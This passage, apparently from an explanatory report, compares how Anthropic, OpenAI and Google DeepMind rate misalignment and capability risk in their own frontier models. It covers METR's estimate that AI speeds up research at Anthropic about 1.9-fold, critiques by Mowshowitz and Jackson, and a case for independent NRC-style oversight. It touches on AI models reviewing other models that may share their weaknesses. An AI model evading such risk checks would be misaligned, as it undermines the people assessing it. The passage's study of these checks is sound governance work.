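| Misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5 is "very low" | None for the risk | Anthropic, with some alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute |
| Misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 is "low" | None for the risk | Anthropic, relying on its August Risk Report |
| Claude Opus 5.5 has not dramatically sped up AI research | A sustained doubling of the pace | Anthropic, with consistent results from outside testers |
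| GPT-6.1 Astra is not fit for release | None in Jain's statement | OpenAI |

The judgement with a number in this table concerns capability, and later evidence shows that people can still dispute such judgements. In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, still rating its misalignment risk "low". Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with that rating but objected to Anthropic's conclusion about AI research. METR had just estimated, for a different internal model of similar ability, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because the central estimate is just below two and the range extends well above it, there is no strong reason for confidence that the company is under the threshold. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on each risk and then decides largely by intuition.

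*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, notes that METR, an outside group, questioned the method behind the misalignment rating in Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Agreement from an independent group is stronger evidence than another internal review, but it adds less if both rely on the same tests. The Risk Report also includes a review by Claude, which may have the same weaknesses as the models it is judging.

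Developers have generally made the final decision themselves, whereas nuclear power stations are checked by NRC inspectors who don't work for them. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, lists the bodies responsible: Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust for high-risk cases, internal councils at Google DeepMind, and at OpenAI an advisory group that reports to the company's leaders and a board committee.

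Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI could have released the model instead, and the public would have had no more say. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could make their judgements easier to compare. But it would need independence from the companies that created it, and a stated limit on risk, before it could do for AI what the NRC does for reactors.
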